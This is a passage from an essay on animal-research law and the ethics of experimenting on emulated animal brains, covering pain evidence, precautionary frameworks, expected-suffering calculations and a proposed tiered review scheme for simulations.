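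Review committees are supposed to apply common standards, but if two of them reach opposite decisions on the same mouse experiment, whether it goes ahead depends partly on where the scientists work. Savulescu thinks this inconsistency arises because members have wide discretion to decide cases on intuition. He worries in particular that they can make an experiment look acceptable by overestimating its benefit to people or underestimating its harm to the animals.

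But inconsistent committees could still reduce suffering. Two committees might disagree about whether to approve an experiment but both require better pain relief. Researchers might also abandon their worst ideas, or plan more humane versions, because they know a committee will read the application. Plous and Herzog could not have detected either effect, because every application in their study came from a laboratory that already faced review.

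A better test would compare similar experiments with and without review. The United States might allow this comparison, because privately funded laboratories can often experiment on mice outside the federal system, but those laboratories don't have to report what they do to the mice. Comparing a country before and after it introduced review would be easier, but anaesthetics and experimental methods also improve over time, so it would be hard to know what caused any change.

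Review has some value because it gives someone other than the experimenter the power to refuse permission and requires researchers to plan for an animal's pain before it happens. But its benefits for animals are more assumed than measured, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the system for simulations.

### What the law means by an animal

The European directive protects "live non-human vertebrate animals" and live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). It also covers larvae that can feed themselves and mammal foetuses in the last third of development. The UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covers "any living vertebrate other than man and any living cephalopod".

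American law has more gaps. The current Animal Welfare Act, published on the US government's GovInfo site, applies to "any live or dead dog, cat, monkey (nonhuman primate mammal), guinea pig, hamster, rabbit", and to other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture chooses to include. In 2002 Congress excluded birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that are bred for research, and the US Department of Agriculture changed its regulations to match in 2004. These are the ordinary laboratory rats and mice, so the Act does not cover the mouse in the pain experiment.

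The Public Health Service Policy fills much of this gap. It applies to research that NIH and other Public Health Service agencies carry out or fund, and it defines an animal as "any live, vertebrate animal used or intended for use in research". An NIH-funded team therefore needs a committee's approval to injure a mouse. A company that pays for its own experiments on laboratory mice may fall outside both sets of rules, although some follow similar standards voluntarily.

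| Rule | Laboratory mice | Larval fish that feed themselves | Octopuses | Flies and worms | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US Animal Welfare Act | No, if bred for research | No | No | No | No |
| US Public Health Service Policy | Yes, in research it funds | Yes, in research it funds | No | No | No |

None of the definitions mentions computers, but they exclude simulations because a program isn't a live vertebrate, a cephalopod or a warm-blooded animal, however closely it matches one. The British Act is especially clear, because it treats an animal as alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. An emulated mouse has no circulation, and researchers have to slice up the original mouse's brain to make it.

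Researchers building an emulation would still need approval for some of the work, such as opening a living mouse's skull to record its neurons. Once the program was running, they could damage a simulated nerve, withhold simulated painkillers and repeat the experiment on a thousand copies without further approval.

A government could not easily fix this by reinterpreting the existing rules. British ministers can issue an order extending the Act to other invertebrates, such as flies or crabs. But the Act defines invertebrates as animals, so covering simulations would almost certainly require new legislation. The American Secretary of Agriculture has a similar power, but it is limited to warm-blooded animals and so does not extend to emulations.

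### Why octopuses count and flies don't

Lawmakers can extend protection to very different creatures when the evidence changes, as they did with cephalopods. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, the UK added the common octopus to its Act in 1993, after officials considered evidence about its nervous system and its potential to suffer. It added all other living cephalopods in 2013. The European Union had already included them in its 2010 directive, citing scientific evidence that they could experience pain and distress.

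American rules have moved more slowly. The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *Protections for cephalopods* (2022) reports that 19 members of Congress asked for the Public Health Service Policy to cover cephalopods. NIH consulted on guidance for cephalopod research in late 2023 but had not published a final version by July 2026. NIH says on its cephalopod page that it expects institutions to treat the animals humanely, although the Policy doesn't cover them and applicants don't have to justify using them as they would vertebrates.

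Officials in Britain and Europe protected octopuses without proof that they feel pain, because the evidence made pain likely enough to matter. That precedent is encouraging for someone who wants to protect simulations, but octopuses were a much easier case. An octopus is a living animal that an inspector can find in a tank, and officials could cover it by adding a few words to the existing rules.

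Flies and worms remain outside all four sets of rules. An experimenter can amputate a fly's leg to study chronic pain without the approval that the same experiment on a vertebrate would require. A simulated fly therefore currently has no less legal protection in the laboratory than a living one. By Birch and colleagues' criteria, there is strong evidence of pain in adult flies and in true crabs, which are also outside the rules. So the legal boundary doesn't closely follow the current evidence about which animals can suffer.

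The rules encourage scientists to use flies. Under the directive, researchers who have a choice of procedures should prefer animals with the lowest capacity for pain. In the United States, the University of Pittsburgh's *Requirements for Vertebrate Animal Section* tells grant applicants to explain why an alternative, such as a computational model or an invertebrate, wouldn't work, so a simulated mouse and an unprotected fly both count as ways to avoid harming animals.

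### Simulations as replacements

The directive requires member countries to ensure that, wherever possible, researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method that doesn't involve live animals. If an emulated mouse predicted the effects of painkillers as well as living mice did, a European reviewer would have good reason to refuse permission to use living mice. The directive's stated final goal is to replace live animals in science completely, as soon as that becomes possible.

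US lawmakers have favoured methods that don't use animals for decades. Congress found in 1985 that such tests were faster, cheaper and more accurate for some purposes. But the pressure to use them has grown sharply since April 2025, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published plans to phase out animal testing requirements for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies (BiopharmaTrend, *NIH launches initiative to prioritize human based research technologies*, 2025). The Environmental Protection Agency announced that month that it would also phase out animal tests (Humane World Action Fund, *NIH joins FDA and EPA in pivotal shift toward human-based research*, 2025).

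NIH (2025) followed on 29 April with a plan to reduce animal use in the research it funds. In July, NIH said it would stop issuing funding calls limited to animal models, and named computational approaches among the alternatives. But it later explained that scientists could still propose any model they thought appropriate, including animals. In June 2026, NIH announced a new office to develop and test non-animal methods, including computational tools.

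In 2023 the European Commission promised to draw up a plan for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessments, and in November 2025 the UK government published a strategy for replacing animals in science.

These policies may give mouse emulation only limited support. The American agencies mostly want models of human biology, partly because results in mice often fail to carry over to people. A perfect copy of a mouse's brain would avoid the use of live mice, but it would fail to predict human results in the same ways that live mice do. The policies are most likely to benefit models of human organs and tissues, or simpler programs that predict whether a chemical is toxic. Still, a laboratory that studied pain in mice and wanted to show it was using fewer animals would have an obvious reason to try a simulated mouse.

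Russell and Burch would not have counted every such program as a replacement, because their book defined replacement as the use of non-sentient material in place of conscious living vertebrates. European law has kept the part about live animals but dropped the requirement that whatever replaces them can't feel. The difference has had no practical importance so far, because nobody seriously thinks a dish of skin cells or a program for predicting toxicity can suffer. But if an emulated mouse in chronic pain could suffer, an experiment on it would count as a replacement under the directive but not under the principle that inspired it.

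## Does a small chance of suffering justify protecting simulated animals?

If an emulated mouse can suffer, a laboratory that uses it in place of a living mouse may only move the suffering into a computer. Scientists will probably have to decide how to treat such programs while philosophers still disagree about whether the programs feel anything. Anders Sandberg would treat an emulation much as we treat the animal, and Thomas Metzinger would ban the research that might produce one. Their critics think the chance of suffering is too small, or too poorly defined, to justify either policy.

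### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg proposes the simplest rule. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying that scientists should start by supposing that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, an experiment too painful to do on a mouse would also be too painful to do on an emulated mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that he expected no agreement on whether emulations can suffer and no easy way to prove the answer, so he would rather be safe than sorry.

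Sandberg also distrusts the thought that "it is just a simulation". People who build a simulation know how its parts work, which can give them the illusion that they know everything about it, but they still have to run it to find out what it does. The thought is also convenient for institutions, because a laboratory that accepts it has less work to do and can avoid an awkward subject at planning meetings. He thinks that once people have decided something doesn't matter morally, many of them have a motive to keep believing it.

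Most modellers are probably right that their current programs feel nothing. But that belief is also convenient for them, which is a good reason to have someone else make the judgement, as the law already requires for experiments on mice.

Sandberg's rule covers emulations, but most simulations will copy an animal only partly and may not share its mental properties even if functionalism is true. The rule also protects an emulation only as much as the original animal is protected. Laboratories can do almost anything to a living fly, so an emulated fly would get almost no protection. Birch (2024) makes this objection in *The Edge of Sentience* to a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would give an AI that might be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. In a country where laboratory rats have no protection, the AI could end up with none either.

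The rule also gives emulations too much weight. If an emulated mouse counts exactly as much as a living one, a laboratory that replaces a thousand mice with a thousand emulations has achieved nothing for animals. Sandberg probably wouldn't accept that conclusion, since IEET's summary of his talk presents the emulation as the ideal laboratory animal. We can explain why the replacement is an improvement only if we consider how likely the emulation is to suffer.

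### Precautions in proportion to the risk

Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the review behind the eight criteria for pain, tries to match precautions to the evidence. He begins his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she wrote that having her airway suctioned was terrifying and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

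Birch argues that wrongly treating someone as unfeeling tends to do terrible harm, whereas the downsides of unnecessary care are often smaller and easier to control. Bainbridge's case is persuasive partly because she had a human brain, and we know that human brains can produce pain. We don't know whether any computer can, so the argument for treating a simulated mouse with the same caution is weaker.

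Birch calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the candidate's welfare and design precautions. An "investigation priority" falls short of this standard, but further research could make it a candidate. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking which of these categories a system belongs to, if either, instead of whether it is sentient.

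On current evidence the roundworm is only an investigation priority, so Birch wouldn't count even a perfect emulation of it as a sentience candidate. Adult insects and mice are candidates, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of them must be too if it moves through a real or virtual environment and shows the behaviour that made the animal a candidate. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to matter for behaviour, but he thinks we shouldn't risk assuming that it does.

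None of the existing fly simulations comes close to this standard. Eon's fly, for example, does not tend its injuries or weigh food against harm. An emulated zebrafish might also fall short at first, because modellers are copying larvae, and Birch limits his claim about vertebrates to adults and leaves the larval stages for further research.

If a simulation is a candidate for sentience, people have to consider which precautions would be proportionate, but the simulation doesn't gain any particular rights. Birch proposes four tests for proportionality. A precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, do no more harm than it needs to, and be consistent with how people handle similar risks. Suppose a laboratory wants to study how an emulated mouse learns to walk again after a nerve injury. Blocking the simulated pain might reduce the risk enough. Cancelling the study would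 reduce it further but fail the third test, because the laboratory has a less harmful way to protect the mouse.

Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to apply these tests. He also wants regulation in place before the first artificial candidate exists.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that nearly everything in Birch's scheme depends on what counts as proportionate, which he leaves to the panels. No panel would demolish London to save the insects that die there every year, but it isn't clear that Birch's principles explain why not. Suppose that insects have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and that, if they are, each has a millionth of a person's sentience. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so a panel that represented every species in proportion to its expected sentience would have roughly a hundred members representing insects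 for each one representing people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Birch's framework gives moderate results only because the panel members are human.

That is a fair criticism of the framework as a general theory, but it matters less for laboratory research. Precautions for one simulation would cost far less than demolishing London. European reviewers also already weigh harm to mice against benefits to people, however imperfectly, so a panel could use those judgments as a comparison when assessing an emulated mouse.

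### Should anyone build them?

Birch would let most of the research continue. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that the evolution of nervous systems has already caused one "explosion" of suffering, and that computers could cause another. He thinks conscious machines could one day far outnumber humans.

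Metzinger thinks nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be enormous and irreversible. We have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to different kinds of hardware, so he thinks nobody can calculate this risk. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk anyway. The end date he proposes is provisional, because research into artificial suffering might justify ending the ban earlier or extending it.

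Once a team had published a mouse emulation, nobody could recall every copy. Any suffering in the emulation could therefore be called irreversible, even though anyone running a copy could switch that copy off.

Birch thinks Metzinger's proposed ban should be taken seriously. He asks whether we would go back to the 1950s, if we could, and stop farmers from breeding very fast-growing chickens and raising them in huge warehouses. Preventing that suffering then would have been much easier than ending it now. But he objects to the word "knowingly" in the ban, because it would exempt a modeller who had never wondered whether her program could suffer. People can be reckless without knowing it, like a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely.

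Without that word, someone has to decide which projects are risky enough to ban. One option Birch considers is to ban every known route to a sentience candidate, including any neuron-by-neuron emulation of a candidate's nervous system. Modellers could then still emulate the worm's nervous system, but not the adult fly's or the mouse's.

A ban on emulating certain animals might at least be practical. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* says that a general halt to AI research is currently infeasible because rival countries have strong reasons to continue, but that smaller changes of direction may be possible. Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, although Eon Systems evidently disagrees.

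*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and attributes this to a category error. It also presents him as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of suffering, but his paper claims only that they might.

More seriously, a ban could prolong the ignorance used to justify it. Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it. Sandberg thinks we may not learn whether software can suffer until someone builds a human emulation and asks it. If they are both right, waiting until 2050 might leave us knowing little more about emulations than we do now. A ban would also remove a possible substitute for living mice, whose pain is much less doubtful.

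Saad and Bradley, who proposed the test based on human brains, favour a presumption against creating some kinds of system, including coarse brain emulations. Unlike a ban, a presumption allows them to be created if there is a good enough reason. Coarse emulations are presumably a special concern because they don't match any brain closely enough to pass the test, so we can't use it to learn what they feel.

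However, modellers can hardly build a faithful copy without building coarse ones first, and most coarse copies are less likely to feel anything. The presumption seems reasonable for a half-finished mouse model that has pain pathways but nothing to relieve the pain. It is much weaker for a fly model that runs for one second and never changes its connections.

### The costs of caution

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that "err on the side of caution" means little until someone says which error to avoid. A cautious scientist might wait for strong evidence for fear of publishing something false, or warn people on weak evidence for fear of missing a poison. Similarly, we could prioritize not hurting a program that might suffer, or not restricting people for the sake of a program that probably can't.

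They find the second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, who thought that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If a speculative harm were enough, almost anyone could justify stopping his neighbours from doing something he disliked. On this view, the government should leave the hobbyist with a simulated fly in Super Mario alone until there is real evidence that the fly can be hurt.

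Researchers who study pain might also object that caution would delay treatments for patients. That depends on what they would do otherwise. If an emulated mouse went through the same review as a living one, the experiment would be no slower than experiments on living mice are today, though it would be slower than an experiment without review. A ban would harm patients more if emulations turned out to predict the effects of drugs better or faster than mice do, but nobody has shown that they would.

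Birch worries that mistaken claims about sentient AI could draw attention away from animals. Living flies and crabs, which the main rules for animal experiments leave out, deserve that attention much more than any existing program does. A committee that reviews simulated flies has less time for real ones. But concern for simulated animals can also lead to concern for living ones, because anyone who explains why we should protect an emulated fly will probably notice that the same reasons apply to a real fly. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

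These costs make it hard to justify expensive precautions for the simulations that exist now. They are a weaker reason to ignore a faithful simulation of a mouse, which would be much more likely to suffer and for which precautions could be inexpensive.

### A thousand mice or a hundred thousand copies

An illustrative calculation shows how much the chance of suffering matters. Suppose a drug experiment would leave 1,000 mice in pain for ten days, and a simulation could give the same answer. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that each simulated mouse would suffer as much as a living one. If the researchers run 1,000 simulated mice for ten simulated days each, the expected suffering equals that of

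0.01 × 1,000 = 10 living mice.

Under these assumptions, replacing the mice with a simulation greatly reduces expected suffering, and banning the simulation would cause much more expected suffering than it prevented. But the reduction shrinks as the researchers run more copies. At 100,000 copies, the expected suffering equals that of the original 1,000 mice, and above that number the simulation is worse.

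A drug company could easily want 100,000 copies of a simulated mouse. It would need that many to test 1,000 compounds at five doses each, with 20 simulated mice per dose. The company would never have tested so many compounds on living mice, so most of those runs wouldn't spare a living animal.

The calculation should also include the animals that researchers use to build the model. Sandberg made this point in a talk that io9 reported, saying that we can't simulate animal tests until we have accurate simulations, which will probably require tests on animals. Let M be the number of living mice the simulation spares, B the number harmed in building it, p the chance that a simulated mouse suffers, and N the number of simulated mice. If every mouse involved would suffer equally, the simulation causes less expected suffering as long as

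B + pN < M, or N < (M − B) / p.

Schons's plan to record from a different cubic millimetre in each mouse would take roughly 500 mice to cover the whole brain. Those mice would have surgery and ten hours of recording, so counting each one as if it had suffered ten days of pain is probably too pessimistic. The table shows how many simulated mice researchers could run before the expected suffering matched that of the 1,000 living mice.

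| Chance that a simulated mouse suffers equally | Limit if building the model harms no mice | Limit if building the model harms 500 mice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | about 3,300 | about 1,700 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 |

If building the model harmed 2,000 mice, replacing this one experiment would not make up for that harm, even if the simulation certainly felt nothing. The model is easier to justify if it is reused. If building it harmed 500 mice and it replaced ten such experiments, the limit at a 1 per cent chance of suffering would be 950,000 simulated mice, or 95,000 per experiment.

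A 1 per cent chance of suffering is probably too low for a faithful emulation. About a third of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favour functionalism. That share isn't the probability that functionalism is true, but suppose we give it a one-in-three chance and are 90 per cent confident that the emulation copies the functions that matter. The chance that the emulation suffers is then about 30 per cent, even if it couldn't suffer on any other theory. The company's 100,000 runs would be about 30 times over the limit. The chance might be far below 1 per cent for a crude simulation, but its results for the drug would also be less reliable, so researchers might have to repeat the experiment on living mice.

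An average also leaves out how the risk is distributed. The copies all run the same program, so most likely either all of them suffer or none does. If so, a 1 per cent chance of suffering with 100,000 copies means a 99 per cent chance that nothing suffers and a 1 per cent chance that 100,000 simulated mice do. The calculation treats that gamble as equal to the certain suffering of 1,000 mice. If we share Metzinger's fear of a catastrophe, we should stop well short of the limit, but we might go beyond it if we think known harm to real animals should count for more than speculative harm to programs.

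### Copies, speed and deletion

The calculation assumes that every copy adds suffering, which isn't obvious if the copies are identical. A short forum post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, presents five cases. In the first, someone scans John Smith's brain, tortures him, and then restores him to his previous state. In the second, someone repeatedly runs a simulation of his brain being tortured for ten seconds. In the third, someone stores each step of the simulation on a disk. The writer is fairly sure that the first case is wrong and the last is harmless, but can't find a clear boundary between the wrong cases and the harmless ones.

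A functionalist has a reason to distinguish running a simulation from storing it, because each state of the simulated brain produces the next only during a run. On this view, a laboratory could re-examine an experiment by studying the recording, without causing any more pain.

It is harder to say whether a second identical run makes things worse. Bostrom and Shulman propose that it doubles the amount of experience. If it didn't, a team in Tokyo could make its experiment harmless by discovering that a team in Toronto had already run the same program, which seems absurd. But some computers do every calculation twice to catch errors, and it seems strange that this should double a simulated mouse's pain. Counting each run separately seems the safer policy, and it would place little burden on researchers. Because an identical run gives an identical result, they would normally change the drug,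 the dose or the random noise, and the copies would soon have different experiences.

A simulation that runs 100 times faster than a living brain gets through ten days of pain in less than two and a half hours. The Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so the same ten days would take it more than three years. If the same things happen inside the simulated mouse in both cases, it is hard to see why the slow run would contain thousands of times more suffering. We should therefore measure suffering in simulated time rather than real time. Faster computers would then let a laboratory cause more suffering in an afternoon. Pausing a mouse in pain wouldn't prolong its pain, because nothing happens to it during the pause.

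Deleting an emulation is harder to compare with anything that happens to living animals. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. Deleting a program need not cause suffering, and it ends nothing permanently if there is a backup. He suggests emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only the memories formed since the last backup. For an emulated mouse, losing a few days of memories seems a minor harm at most.

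*Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of Sandberg's paper, reports his question about what happens if we "kill" one version of an emulation but leave others running. Suppose a laboratory makes a thousand copies of a mouse, runs them for an hour and deletes all but one. It seems sensible to treat deletion like the painless killing of a laboratory mouse, which the rules allow, and to worry mainly about what happens before it. If death is bad for a mouse because it misses a pleasant future, then each deleted copy has lost one, but so has every file that nobody ever runs, and hardly anyone would think a laboratory had a duty to run them all.

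If a simulated mouse is in pain that nobody can relieve, deleting it may be the kindest option. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that laboratories could accumulate many damaged human emulations that they can't cure and aren't allowed to switch off. The problem is less serious for mice, because European laboratories already have to kill real mice whose pain would last.

Restoring a simulated mouse from a backup doesn't undo its suffering. If John Smith were tortured and then restored from an earlier backup, he would still have been tortured, even though he would have no memory or trace of it. A mouse restored to the morning before its nerve injury has no pain and nothing to dread, but the earlier run still contained ten days of pain. Backups also make it easy to repeat the injury ten thousand times, starting with the same healthy mouse each time.

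### When the probabilities are tiny

Multiplying the chance of suffering by the number of victims works reasonably well for the 1,000 mice, but it gives strange results when the chance is minute and the number is enormous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss one such case, which the philosopher Jeff Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging". There may be a very small chance that microbes are sentient, but there are so many of them that their expected welfare could outweigh everyone else's. Sebo doesn't conclude that he should devote his life to the microbes in his body.

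Small simulations create the same problem. Suppose we give the three-neuron circuit behind one of the worm's choices a one-in-a-billion chance of suffering as much as an injured mouse. A trillion runs would then contain as much expected suffering as 1,000 injured mice. If we changed the chance to one in a trillion, the total would equal the suffering of one mouse. No evidence could show which figure is closer to the truth, so the calculation only restates our guess in a more impressive form.

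The same reasoning can also justify running as many copies of a tiny program as possible. If the program might suffer, it might also be happy, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of great happiness would be a reason to make more copies. Metzinger avoids this conclusion because he thinks preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, but people who weigh the two equally can't avoid it this way.

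Treating every possible harm as certain doesn't help either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that some possible harms are incompatible, so we can't prepare for all of them this way. Deleting a simulated mouse might deprive it of a good life, but leaving it running might prolong its agony, so a rule that treated both harms as certain would forbid both choices.

Birch avoids much of this by requiring a realistic possibility supported by evidence. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it can let through many small risks that add up. If 1,000 projects each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a suffering program, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. Regulators who assessed projects one at a time might ignore every one, so they would need to consider the field as a whole.

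Still, some threshold is better than none. The 1 per cent in the mouse example is also a guess, but researchers can improve it by checking which of the mouse's pain mechanisms the simulation contains and whether they work as they do in the animal. Researchers have no comparable way to improve the one-in-a-billion guess about three neurons, so it seems reasonable to leave the neurons out of the calculation until they have one.

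## What would welfare review for simulated animals require?

A committee reviewing an experiment on an emulated mouse would have to decide what counts as one subject, how to limit pain in a program, and which models need its approval. Several philosophers have proposed partial answers, but most of them were writing about artificial minds in general, so their ideas need adapting to emulated animals.

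### Virtual painkillers and a decent cage

Sandberg has made the most practical suggestions. He told Live Science that scientists might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. According to io9, he also wants emulated animals to have a good quality of life, which would require a simulated body and surroundings that aren't too dull.

A virtual painkiller could work better than a real one because a modeller could block one signal and change nothing else. Morphine eases a mouse's pain but also affects its gut, breathing and alertness. "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain," Sandberg told Ars Technica.

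The modeller has to know which signals those are. Removing the simulated nociceptors would stop an injury from hurting, but the mouse would also stop protecting its paw, which could ruin a study of how it walks. Silencing the counterparts of the amygdala neurons that Corder's team found would be more precise, because it would leave reflexes intact. But silencing those neurons in living mice only partly suppressed the other signs of pain, so some unpleasantness may remain in the simulation. A simulated mouse that feels no pain could also still be hungry or terrified.

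Good surroundings for a simulated mouse would include company, because mice are social. Real company would require the laboratory to run a second simulated mouse, which might also suffer. A crude puppet that moves and smells like a mouse might be enough.

### Borrowing from animal research

Sandberg's measures leave the experimenter in charge. In The Next Web's *Here's why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (2019), the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel propose oversight committees modelled on those for animal and stem-cell research. Scientists and non-scientists on these committees would weigh each project's risks against its benefits. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected the committees to approve all the AI research of the time, but still wanted them set up early, so that protections for artificial minds could come before any scandal. Society began to protect human and animal subjects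 properly only after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American officials left infected men untreated for decades.

In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and several other researchers also drew on animal research in their recommendations for AI companies. They want companies to acknowledge that some AI systems might soon matter morally, to assess how likely this is for each system, and to prepare policies for treating such systems well. The assessment would adapt the method behind Birch's eight criteria for pain. Assessors would look for many signs, express their conclusions as probabilities and consult outsiders. Because companies can train a program to imitate almost any behaviour, assessors would rely more on its internal structure. Long, Sebo and their co-authors treat research ethics as a model for the policies, but warn against repeating the mistakes of some existing frameworks.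 They ask companies to take cheap first steps, without asking them to commit to stopping any of their work.

This advice fits a simulated mouse better than it fits most AI systems, because biologists already know a good deal about which brain structures make injury unpleasant for mice. But it doesn't include a standard for when a committee should refuse an experiment.

Saad and Bradley's scheme is much stricter. Engineers may build an advanced digital system only if they can infer its experiences using the test based on human brains. They must then monitor its functional states and keep it out of any state associated with suffering. They could do this by protecting it from harmful stimuli or by changing how it responds to them. Engineers may not simply delete its "pain center", because the system would no longer match a normal human and nobody could say what it felt.

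Taken literally, the scheme would rule out an emulated mouse, which fails the test from the start, but the monitoring is still worth copying. Saad and Bradley consider one monitoring rule that forbids states known to indicate suffering and another that permits only states that clearly don't involve suffering. They think the second is morally preferable. The difference matters most for a faulty copy of a mouse, whose activity may resemble nothing in the records, because only the second rule would stop the run.

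### The precedent of brain organoids

Research guidelines already cover one non-animal subject that might possibly feel something, the brain organoid, which is a piece of neural tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that scientists grow from human stem cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that sort experiments into levels, from those that need no specialised review to those that should not be done. The 2021 edition exempted most organoid research from specialised review. The society saw no biological evidence that brain organoids were conscious or felt pain, but it asked researchers to watch for ethical problems as they grew organoids for longer or joined several together.

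A 2025 update covered models of early human embryos, which are also made from stem cells. It called for oversight of all three-dimensional models and for researchers to decide in advance when each experiment would end.

An organoid and an emulated mouse are doubtful cases for opposite reasons. The organoid consists of living neurons, so it meets the requirement for living tissue, and Chomanski notes that organoids may avoid Mandelbaum's objections to brain emulation. But it has no sense organs, no body and only a rough version of a brain's layout. The emulated mouse would have the layout but no living tissue. Someone who isn't sure whether tissue or organisation matters has a reason to monitor both.

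The graded levels and the fixed end point would suit simulations well. The request to watch for problems would not, because it doesn't require anyone to check at a particular time. A team could keep adding features to a simulated mouse without anyone ever having to ask whether it could suffer.

### What should trigger review?

The species of the original animal is the easiest trigger to apply. A copy of a mouse needs more attention than a copy of a roundworm, since we are much surer that mice can suffer. But using species alone would require approval for far too many simulations, including a student's model of ten neurons from a mouse's eye. If the rules followed existing animal law, they might also exempt a simulated crab.

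High fidelity should count towards review, but low or unknown fidelity shouldn't exempt a model from it. A regulator could ask for the results of the two tests that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, which good modellers will have anyway. The first measures how well the model predicts recordings its makers kept back, and the second measures how closely its movements match the animal's once it has a body. But a model might predict a resting mouse's brain activity very well and still predict very little of what happens after an injury. A fidelity threshold would also exempt faulty copies, some of which might suffer more than the animal, and a laboratory could stay below the threshold by never running the tests.

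Requiring approval only for embodied simulations would leave a similar loophole, because a team could delete the simulated leg and send the signals of an injured nerve straight to the simulated brain. A better test for pain is whether the model receives signals that represent damage, whatever their source, and whether those signals can reach the parts that make an injury matter to the animal.

A scheme with four levels might look like this:

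| What the simulation contains | What its makers would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little of a nervous system for distress to be a realistic possibility | Nothing | The three neurons behind one of the worm's choices |
| A whole brain, or a large part of one, from an animal that may be sentient, but without much of what makes harm unpleasant | File a short description and update it when they add pain pathways, learning or neuromodulators | Eon's fly, the Fugaku mouse cortex |
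| Damage signals that reach the rest of the brain and can have lasting effects there, or a comparable mechanism for fear or hunger | Get approval before running it | A mouse with an injured nerve that can learn where it finds relief |
| The same, in an experiment likely to cause severe and lasting distress that nobody will relieve | Not run it, except with special permission | An emulated mouse left in severe chronic pain for months |

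Much of the review would happen at the second level. Its form would take at most an hour to complete, and the requirement to update it would create an occasion for checking, which the organoid guidelines lack.

### Who decides?

Basl and Schwitzgebel propose committees that include AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested community members. For simulated animals, it would be sensible to add someone who studies pain in the living species, a veterinarian, and a modeller from outside the project who can read its code. Metzinger complained that conscious machines would have no representative on any ethics committee. The committee could assign one member to argue for the simulated animal, as a lawyer may represent a child in court.

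Few people know enough about both pain and large brain models, so a single national committee might work better at first than one at every university. It could also avoid some of the inconsistency that Plous and Herzog found among American animal committees.

The members would still disagree about whether a program can feel anything. In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the animal ethicist Gary Comstock credits the chatbot Claude with four of the five capacities he finds in animals such as dogs and pigs, including using concepts and reasoning about causes. He denies it the fifth, sentience, because he thinks pain requires organic material.

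Comstock considers the objection that, since eyes evolved several times from different beginnings, feeling might also arise in more than one way. He replies that many mechanisms can do an eye's job of extracting information about the outside world, but pain, much as in Seth's account, is about a body that has to stay alive. He calls his view "a considered hunch rather than a proof".

If committee members voted according to their own theories of consciousness, the outcome would depend on who sat on the committee. Members who shared Comstock's hunch would approve any experiment on an emulated mouse, while those who agreed with Sandberg would treat the emulation like a living animal. The law or the funder should therefore require the committee to proceed as if a simulation with the relevant mechanisms might suffer. Members would then debate whether a particular model has those mechanisms, a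 question that evidence can help answer. Comstock could accept this rule without changing his mind, since he recalls the philosopher Tom Regan saying that we should draw the line around beings that matter morally in pencil.

### The 3Rs in software

For a simulation, replacement would mean running the smallest model sufficient for the research question. A team testing whether a drug reduces firing in a damaged nerve can simulate the nerve without the rest of the mouse.

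Reduction would naturally be measured in simulated mouse-days rather than mainly by the number of animals, because one simulated mouse can go through any number of runs. A simulated mouse-day is one day in the life of one simulated mouse, however fast the computer runs.

Saved files make large reductions possible. A team can copy a mouse, give the drug to one copy and an inactive injection to the other, and compare the two. Because the copies have the same history, most of the variation between animals cancels out. The rule of thumb for group sizes in living mice, 16/d², then becomes

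n = 16 × (1 − r) / d²

where n is the number of pairs and r is the correlation between the results of the two copies in a pair. If d is 0.8 and the results are unrelated, the team needs 25 pairs. If r is 0.9, the formula gives 2.5. It is unreliable for such small numbers, but half a dozen pairs would probably do.

All the copies come from one mouse, so the team can run more of them to learn about that mouse, but not about other mice. Ten thousand runs could establish very precisely that a drug helps this mouse, whose spinal cord may be unusual. This is a scientific reason to limit copies, apart from welfare, and a committee should ask what the last thousand runs would add.

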